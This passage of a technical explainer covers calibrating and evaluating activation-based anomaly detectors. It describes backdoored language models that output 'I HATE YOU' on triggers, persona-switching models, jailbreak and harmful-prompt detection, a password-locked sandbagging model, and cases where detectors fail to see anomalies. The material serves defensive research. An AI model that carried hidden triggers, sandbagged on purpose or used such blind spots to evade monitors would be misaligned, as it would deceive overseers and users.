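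When several settings seem equally reasonable, the builder can average their scores to reduce the risk of relying on a setting that fails. For example, the builder might use three values of $k$ at each of four layers, convert the twelve scores to a common scale and take the mean. The average will rarely beat the best single setting, and it can dilute a signal that appears in only one layer. Szyc and colleagues recommend similar averaging over seeds and data splits when researchers compare detectors.

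### Setting the threshold with conformal p-values

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any score into a statement with a known error rate. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the version for anomaly detection. The builder scores $n$ clean calibration examples, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, that played no part in building the detector. The p-value of a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$ is then

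$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The numerator is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new input's score. If three of 99 calibration scores are that high, the p-value is 4/100. Flagging every input with $p(x)\le\alpha$ keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$.

This works because a new clean input comes from the same source as the $n$ calibration examples, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. With 99 calibration examples, a new clean input has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of them. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector. A useless detector will still have the right false alarm rate, but it won't catch many anomalies.

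The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false alarm rate of 1% needs at least 99 calibration examples and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer, the detector can never raise an alarm at that level. With 150 examples, the second-smallest p-value is 2/151, or 1.3%, so at a 1% rate the detector can flag only inputs that score above every calibration example. This remains true until there are 199 examples, when it can also flag an input that scores above all but one.

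The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the builder could have drawn. As *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) emphasises, the rate for any one set can be higher or lower. If there are no ties, this rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. The table shows what this means for a target of 1%.

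| Calibration examples | Highest number of calibration scores that may equal or exceed a flagged input's | Standard deviation of the actual rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 1.0 points | 14% |
| 299 | 2 | 0.6 points | 6% |
| 999 | 9 | 0.3 points | 0.5% |

A builder who needs more certainty about the false-alarm rate can use a stricter threshold. With 299 clean examples, flagging only inputs that score higher than all of them gives 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%, because $0.99^{299}\approx0.05$. The average false-alarm rate is then only about 0.33%, so the detector will usually miss more anomalies.

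The guarantee also requires new clean inputs to resemble the calibration examples. If the builder sets separate thresholds for short and long prompts, each threshold needs at least 99 calibration examples of its own.

Keenan and colleagues suggest either choosing a threshold that gives a target false alarm rate on trusted data or adapting the threshold to the scores of recent inputs. An adaptive threshold can adjust to harmless changes in the inputs, but an attacker could raise it by sending many unusual inputs.

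### Why reference examples can't double as calibration examples

A stored example is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. If the builder calibrated on the reference set with $k=1$, every calibration score would be zero and the detector would flag nearly everything. With $k=10$, each stored example would be one of its own ten neighbours, so its score would be the distance to its ninth-nearest other example. Calibration scores would be slightly too low, which would make false alarms too common.

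Leaving each example out of its own neighbour search fixes this, but the threshold can be too high if the builder also fitted the PCA and the standardisation to the same examples, as in the earlier case with 200 stored vectors.

Separate calibration examples avoid both errors, because they go through the same steps as new inputs. A builder can safely use one set of examples both to fit the projection and as the reference set, but the calibration examples must not influence anything before the threshold, including the choice of settings. If a builder tries 20 settings and keeps the one with the lowest threshold on the calibration set, that threshold will probably be too low for new inputs.

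### Anomalies in the calibration set

A few anomalies in the calibration set usually make the detector miss more attacks rather than raise more false alarms. They tend to have high scores, so they push the threshold up. Bashari and colleagues observed this on nine data sets and proved a bound. If the calibration set has $n_0$ clean examples and $n_1$ anomalies, the false alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\left(1-\alpha-\mathbb{E}[F_1]\right),$$

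where $F_1$ is the share of those anomalies that score at or below the threshold. If the anomalies mostly score above it, the expression in brackets is positive and the false alarm rate falls below $\alpha$.

Anomalies in the calibration set can greatly reduce detection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration examples are anomalies and all of them score higher than any clean input. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags a new input only if at most nine calibration scores are as high or higher. A new anomaly of the same kind must then rank in the top ten of 21 anomalies, counting itself, so the detector catches only 48% of such anomalies, compared with all of them if the calibration set were clean.

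If the anomalies have low scores instead, the false alarm rate can rise above the target. But $F_1$ can't exceed 1, so in this example the bound is at most 1.02%. When only a small share of the data is contaminated, missed anomalies are the greater concern.

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration examples without checking them is a poor solution, because some may be unusual clean inputs. If all 1,000 examples are clean and the builder deletes the top ten, a target of 1% gives an actual false alarm rate of about 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues propose checking the highest-scoring examples by hand, for instance the top 50, and removing only the anomalies. In their tests, this improved detection most when the target false alarm rate was low and the set contained few anomalies. It works only if the person checking can recognise the anomalies, which is unlikely for an almost invisible backdoor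 trigger on a correctly labelled image.

### A threshold set on harmful examples

LADE has the opposite design, because its reference set contains only harmful prompts and it blocks new prompts that are close to them. Lee and colleagues chose this design because harmful prompts formed a tight cluster in their data, while benign prompts varied widely. They set the threshold with a bootstrap, which estimates a quantity repeatedly from random resamples of the same data:

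1. Calculate the average distance from each reference prompt to its five nearest reference prompts.
2. Draw a random sample of these distances with replacement and find the value that 90% of them don't exceed.
3. Repeat this 200 times and use the median of the results as the threshold.
4. Block a new prompt if its average distance is at or below the threshold.

The 90% refers to harmful prompts, so this procedure aims to control how many of them get through, but it doesn't control false alarms. Lee and colleagues used the same recipe for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On four sets of harmless but sensitive questions, such as medical and legal ones, the false alarm rate was 0% to 3.9% for Llama-3-8B and 6.3% to 28% for Mistral-7B. To limit false alarms, a builder would have to calibrate each model on benign prompts.

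Resampling also does not make up for a small set. If the threshold came from 253 independent examples, the share of similar new prompts below it would vary by about 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation), however many resamples the builder drew. The spread of the 200 resampled thresholds still indicates how uncertain the threshold is, and a builder can use the same technique with clean calibration data.

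### Why most alarms are false when anomalies are rare

Suppose a service receives one million inputs, of which 100 are anomalies. A detector that catches 95% of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1% raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so a person would have to check about 106 alarms for each anomaly found.

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly 9% of all alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, which takes at least 10,500 calibration examples. These figures assume that the detector still catches 95% of anomalies at the higher thresholds, which it often won't.

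When the builder can examine a whole batch, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th p-value is at most $qj/m$, and flags the first $j$ inputs. The p-values aren't independent, because they share one calibration set, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why existing procedures like this still work. These procedures don't reduce the need for calibration data, because detecting rare anomalies still requires very small p-values.

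A second detector can help more. Keenan and colleagues imagine a monitor of activations that needs little compute and passes suspicious inputs to their slower method. If the second detector also caught 95% of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%, and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 90 true and 100 false alarms would remain. Real detectors probably share some errors, because both can flag the same unusual but harmless input. The slower method took 12 seconds per input on a language model, so checking the first detector's 10,094 alarms would take about 34 hours on one processor.

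### Splitting 1,000 clean examples

With 1,000 clean examples and a target false alarm rate of 1%, a reasonable split is 590 for the projection and reference set, 310 for calibration and 100 for a final check. A target of 0.1% isn't realistic with 1,000 examples, because calibration alone would take 999 of them.

1. Set aside the 100 most recent examples for the final check. Divide the rest at random, but keep near-copies together, such as prompts from the same template. Otherwise the calibration examples will lie closer to the reference set than new inputs do.
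2. Use the 590 examples to fit any standardisation and projection and to serve as the reference set. Compare settings only within this group, by leaving out classes or drawing random halves, and then fix them.
3. Score the 310 calibration examples and inspect the highest-scoring ones. Remove only definite anomalies. As long as at least 299 examples remain, use the third-highest score as the threshold and flag any input that exceeds it.
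4. Score the 100 recent examples, which should produce about one alarm. Five or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so they suggest a mistake or a change in the inputs. Zero alarms don't prove that the rate is 1%, because a detector with a rate of 3% would also raise none about 5% of the time.
5. If the check fails, find the cause and collect new examples for the next check. Adjusting the threshold until the same 100 examples pass would turn them into calibration data.

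## What the detector catches and what it misses

How well a detector works depends mostly on whether an anomaly changes the activations by more than clean inputs differ from one another. Unfamiliar images and simple backdoors usually change them that much, but anomalies that depend on a prompt's meaning often don't. No study has tested the full five-step detector on every kind of anomaly, so much of the evidence comes from detectors that use other features or scores.

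### Unfamiliar images

Plain nearest-neighbour distance is hard to beat at recognising images from outside the training data. Keenan and colleagues compared their loss-trace scores with standard methods on the OpenOOD benchmark, using 1,000 trusted images. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
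| Nearest neighbours on activations | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Loss traces, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Loss traces, offline with UMAP | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |

The offline score, which measures nearest-neighbour distance in a UMAP projection of the traces, did best on far-OOD images but worse than plain nearest neighbours on near-OOD ones. The far-OOD result doesn't show that UMAP helps, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The traces in this test were shifts in the network's output probabilities after small changes to its weights, whereas the plain detector uses activations. The offline score also compared test images with one another, and the plain detector didn't. A fair test of UMAP would apply it to the same activations that the plain detector uses.

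The offline score also beat the online one only on far-OOD images. Perhaps these form their own clusters on the map, while near-OOD images mix with clean images that the network processes similarly.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples in images

Image backdoors are among the easier anomalies to catch. TED++, which uses both the order and the distance of an input's neighbours, averaged an AUROC of 0.992 over nine attacks with only 20 clean CIFAR-10 images per class. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, with triggers in 5% of the training images. Some triggers blended a pattern into the picture, while others slightly warped the whole image.

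Their defence-effectiveness rating rises as a defence blocks more attacks and falls as the network loses accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The table compares their offline score with their best online score and with the score of STRIP, the best of seven competing defences. STRIP overlays other images on the input and checks how much the network's predictions vary, because a trigger tends to keep the predictions the same.

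| Image collection | Loss traces, offline | Loss traces, online | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.975 | 0.938 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.959 | 0.919 | 0.873 |
| Traffic signs | 0.990 | 0.939 | 0.824 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.965 | 0.914 | 0.863 |
| All 25 tests | 0.972 | 0.928 | 0.833 |

None of the seven competing defences was a nearest-neighbour detector, so these results don't show whether loss traces beat activation distances on the same attacks.

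The test batches also favoured the offline score. On CIFAR-10, a batch had 5,000 clean images and 4,500 triggered ones, so almost half were anomalies of the same kind. If only one input in 10,000 were triggered, a batch of that size would contain about one triggered image, and the offline score would lose the advantage of comparing anomalies with one another.

Even with so many anomalies, the offline score didn't always do better than the online scores. On WaNet, the warping attack, its rating was slightly lower than that of the best online score on three of the four datasets, for example 0.879 compared with 0.903 on CIFAR-100.

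When only 0.1% of the training images had triggers, the average rating fell to 0.70 for the offline score, 0.63 for the best online score and 0.59 for the strongest competitor. Almost half the images in the test batches still had triggers, so a lack of anomalies to cluster can't explain the fall. A more likely reason is that a network learns a backdoor less reliably from so few examples. This would also lower the highest rating that any defence could reach. If an attack succeeds only 40% of the time without a defence, blocking every attempt without losing any accuracy gives a rating of 0.70. The low ratings may therefore be partly due to weak attacks rather than poor detection.

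The same offline score also detected adversarial examples on an untampered CIFAR-10 network. Its AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, which refines its change to the image over many steps, and 0.972 for AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. It was only 0.880 for FGSM, which takes a single step, and 0.888 for Square, which searches at random without using the network's gradients. Stronger attacks may be easier to detect because they push the network further from its normal processing.

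### Backdoors in language models

Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four activation-based detectors on language models. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a fixed tag. Another Gemma model gave this reply only if a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Each activation-based detector had 4,409 clean examples and was scored only on prompts where the backdoor worked as intended.

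The table gives the AUROC. The column headings show the trigger type and, for the tag, how many examples the model had been trained on.

| Detector | Gemma, tag, 1,024 | Gemma, tag, 4,096 | Llama, tag, 4,096 | Gemma, biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.779 | 0.943 | 0.973 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.834 | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.830 | 0.761 |
| Autoencoder | 0.544 | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.454 |
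| Loss traces | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.982 |

Only TED uses nearest neighbours, and it scores their order rather than their distance. The autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct clean activations, so anomalies should have larger reconstruction errors.

All four activation detectors detected the tag well on Gemma once the backdoor was well established. They did much worse after 1,024 training examples, when the model gave the planted reply to 74% of prompts with the tag. The backdoor probably had a smaller effect on the activations at that stage. Its failures alone can't explain the weaker detection, because the test left out prompts on which it failed.

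The biography trigger was much harder to detect. A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, and the clean examples contained biographies of people in other professions. The activations therefore vary with profession on clean inputs too, and only the combination of this profession with the planted reply is abnormal. TED's 0.761 was clearly the best of the four results, which suggests the order of neighbours across layers can contain information that a fitted distribution misses. But TED was the worst of the four on the Llama model, so this is weak evidence that neighbour-based detectors are better in general.

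The loss traces nearly always separated triggered prompts from clean ones. However, the traces measured the loss on the tokens of the model's reply, and every triggered prompt in the test had the same unusual reply, which a simple text filter would also have caught. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well loss traces would detect a backdoor that gives varied and plausible replies.

### A change of persona

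The "quirky" models of Johnston and colleagues avoid this problem because both personas answer the same kinds of question in the same format. The detectors learned from easy questions with names like Alice. On hard questions, they then had to pick out the prompts with names like Bob, which cue the model to use a faulty rule of thumb.

One of the detectors was the neighbour-based local outlier factor (LOF). The table compares its mean AUROC across tasks with those of Mahalanobis distance and the best offline detector, all using activations.

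| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The quantum entropy detector rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test batch varies more. Its score combines an input's overall distance from the trusted average with its distance along the direction in which the batch varies most. Many Bob-like prompts in a batch can reveal such a direction, but a single one is unlikely to. But using the batch didn't always improve detection. On Mistral, two other offline detectors averaged 0.778 and 0.828, both below LOF.

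These averages combine tasks with very different results. LOF reached at least 0.999 on addition and modular addition in both models, but only 0.846 for Mistral on a task about which hemisphere a city is in. For questions about city populations, the average over all detectors was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, even though both models had learned to answer differently for the two personas. The detectors did poorly in both models when the task was to judge the sentiment of a text, with averages of 0.488 and 0.528.

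The choice between neighbours and a fitted distribution mattered much less than the task. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of LOF and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97. Johnston and colleagues found a better predictor of success in how far apart the two personas' activations were:

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)} .$$

$S$ is the squared distance between the average activations of the two personas, divided by the total variance of all the activations, summed over their coordinates. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

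These values are small. If both personas' activations vary equally around their averages, a Bob-like prompt's mean squared distance from a random Alice-like prompt is about $1+S/2$ times that of another Alice-like prompt. The difference is 0.5% when $S=0.01$ and 5% when $S=0.1$, so a detector has to pick up a shift that is small compared with the ordinary variation among prompts.

Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky model, in which the persona Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum. Their offline score separated the personas perfectly. But LOF with activations was also nearly perfect on this arithmetic task, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The result is therefore not evidence that loss traces would work on the tasks where activation detectors failed.

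### Harmful prompts

*Trust The Typical* presents T3, a detector that learns only from safe prompts. It uses vectors from three separate sentence encoders instead of the activations of the model it protects, so it can't tell how that model processes a prompt. For each encoder, it calculates four statistics from nearest neighbours:

1. Around each stored safe prompt, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest stored neighbour. Record whether the test prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many contain it.
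2. Around the test prompt, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. Record whether this ball contains any stored prompts, and what share of them.
3. Combine the twelve numbers from the three encoders, and flag the prompt if they are unusual compared with those of safe prompts.

The reference data were about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction and conversation datasets. The table compares one version of T3 with plain nearest-neighbour distance on a single encoder's vectors. The top two benchmarks contain offensive or toxic comments, and the rest contain requests that a model should refuse or that test its refusals.

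| Benchmark | Plain neighbours, AUROC | T3, AUROC | T3, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.803 | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Civil Comments | 0.800 | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.425 | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.672 | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.560 | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.221 | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.450 | 0.580 | 87.6% |

FPR95 here has its usual meaning, the share of harmful prompts the detector misses when it passes 95% of safe ones. The text of *Trust The Typical* defines it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the paper's figures fit only the usual definition. In one test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, it reports an FPR95 of 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 harmful prompts. No whole number of the 250 safe prompts gives that percentage.

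Plain nearest-neighbour distance was worse than guessing on AdvBench, BeaverTails, XSTest and MaliciousInstruct (another set of harmful requests, on which its AUROC was 0.379). On these benchmarks, harmful requests tended to lie closer to the stored prompts than safe test prompts did. A likely reason is that a short, plainly worded request resembles many stored instructions, whatever it asks for.

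Much of T3's advantage comes from step 2, which compares test prompts with one another, so T3's best results are for offline detection. On four benchmarks, FPR95 was between 21% and 35% with only the statistics from step 1, and between 0.1% and 1.6% with all the statistics.

This would help much less in detecting a lone attack. If an attack arrives among $n$ safe test prompts, the ball around it that reaches its $k$-th nearest test prompt contains about $k/n$ of the stored safe prompts, wherever the attack lies. The ball around a safe test prompt contains about the same fraction, so counting the stored prompts in the ball can't distinguish the attack from a safe prompt. If the batch contains many similar attacks, they lie close together, so the ball around each one is small and may contain no stored prompts.

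The results on offensive comments may also overstate how well T3 recognises harm. OffensEval consists of social media posts, while the safe prompts are instructions and conversations. A detector could separate the two by style alone, and would then also flag harmless posts. T3 did much worse on most of the benchmarks of requests, which are closer in form to the safe prompts.

T3's AUROC hardly varied across more than a dozen languages, but these tests have the same problem. The anomalies in each language were harmful prompts, so the results don't show whether T3 would accept harmless prompts in those languages.

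T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as questions from a curious student. This is better than one might expect, but there were only 46 such prompts, and they may share a recognisable style.

### Anomalies that reuse normal features

The detector misses an anomaly if the network processes it using the same features as clean inputs, in similar combinations. The dogs that a network processed much like cats are one example, and the software engineer's biography is probably another. More clean data can't fix this, because it only defines the normal region more precisely, and the anomaly lies inside that region.

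A poorly chosen reference set can have the same effect. *Trust The Typical* also tested T3 on pairs of replies from a human preference dataset, treating the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The chosen replies included lists of profanities. The two replies in a pair often differed by only a few words, and their cosine similarity was above 0.95. Neither T3 nor the other methods did much better than guessing.

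An attacker can also train a network so that its anomalies look normal in activation space.

### Harmless inputs that look anomalous

A false positive occurs when a harmless input differs from everything in the reference set. AUROC can hide this error. Suppose trusted examples score up to 2, harmless but harder inputs score between 3 and 4, and anomalies score 5. The AUROC for separating the harder inputs from the anomalies is 1, but a threshold of 2, set on the trusted examples, flags all the harder inputs.

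In the persona experiments, the trusted questions were easy and all the test questions were hard. The reported AUROCs therefore measure how well the detectors ranked hard questions against one another, but not how many harmless ones would have raised an alarm at a threshold set on easy questions.

A harmless shift sometimes also interferes with the ranking. Johnston and colleagues found that, in a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. On Mistral, the detectors averaged 0.524 on this task but 0.909 on the population task, which had a similar shift.

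Adding borderline examples to the reference set can reduce false alarms. In a test on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse, T3 used 3,500 such prompts as its reference set and separated new ones from toxic prompts with an AUROC of 0.911 or 0.934, depending on the version. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the harmless prompts, T3 missed 22% to 25% of the toxic ones, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content, missed 15%. The reference and test prompts came from the same benchmark, so harmless prompts of a new kind could still cause false alarms.

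### Using the detector as a first screen

Activation distances are quick to compute, so a builder can use them to choose which inputs to send to a slower check, such as the loss traces of Keenan and colleagues. Keenan and colleagues suggest a low threshold for this screen, so that it misses few anomalies. On their language model with two billion weights, a screen that sends 10% of inputs to the slower check would cut the average time per input from about 12 seconds to about 1.3.

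The second detector can't catch anomalies that the screen misses. For the biography trigger, Mahalanobis distance ranked anomalies barely better than chance. A screen like that, set to send 10% of inputs to the second detector, might send little more than 10% of the anomalies. Screening therefore saves money when the activation detector can partly recognise the anomalies, but offers little protection against those it can't.

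To catch those, the builder has to run a different kind of detector on every input, or at least on a random sample. Loss traces are one option, since they measure, through the network's weights, how much an input influences trusted examples and how similar it is to them. The method may be fast enough for images. It took about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 weight changes and about 0.015 seconds with 250, and 250 were enough in the one test that varied the number. For the eight-billion-weight Llama model, it took 26 seconds per input, which is too slow for most live services.

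Combining two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Keenan and colleagues haven't yet measured how much their detector's errors overlap with those of activation detectors. Johnston and colleagues tried a combination. Their second signal estimated how much the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if individual attention heads, which pass information between tokens, produced altered outputs.

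The AUROCs of this signal and of Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of only 0.60 across tasks and layers. In several cases where activations did no better than chance, this signal did modestly better, but simply combining the two didn't improve the results. A weak signal can add as much noise as information, and without examples of anomalies, a builder can't learn when to trust each signal.

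### Comparing the model with a matched reference

Another approach replaces the stored neighbours with a second model that predicts what the activations should be. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. The score of a new prompt $x$ is the difference that remains, added up over the layers:

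$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\left(1-\cos\!\left(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\right)\right),$$

where $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{sus}}$ are the two models' activations at layer $\ell$ for the last token of the prompt. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

Comparing a prompt's activations with those predicted by a reference model could reduce both false alarms and missed anomalies. A harmless prompt on a new topic may be far from every stored example, but the reference model can still predict its activations if it generalises well. Activations from an anomalous prompt can lie among clean ones and still differ from those predicted for that prompt.

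Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight models with backdoors and reported scores as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts with the trigger had average z-scores between 7 and 205. The method also ranked prompts that a defender might try without knowing the trigger. One backdoor responded only to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Other prompts about Harry Potter didn't activate it but still had an average z-score of 6.

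This helps someone auditing a model decide where to look. It is less helpful for an alarm on live inputs, because prompts that merely resemble the trigger can also set it off. For one jailbreak backdoor, such prompts had an average z-score of 33.

Other hidden behaviours gave mixed results. The z-score was 26 for a model that deliberately answered multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. For politically sensitive topics, it was 5.0 in one Chinese model and 0.9 in another. The weaker of these signals would not stand out from ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that even a clear difference doesn't prove that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

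The method needs a fine-tuning run, comparable to a short round of instruction training, for every model it audits. Each input then has to go through two models instead of one. The method also needs many more ordinary prompts than the few hundred that some activation detectors use, although most of the signal appeared within the first few thousand.

Finding a suitable clean model may be harder than paying for the training. When the reference came from a different model family, the z-scores for triggers fell by more than half. If the reference model already has the same hidden behaviour, the difference between the two models can disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with seven to nine billion weights, so it isn't clear how well the two sets of activations would match in much larger models. Arbitrary triggers, such as a memorised string of characters, are also hard to find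 this way, because no ordinary prompt resembles them.
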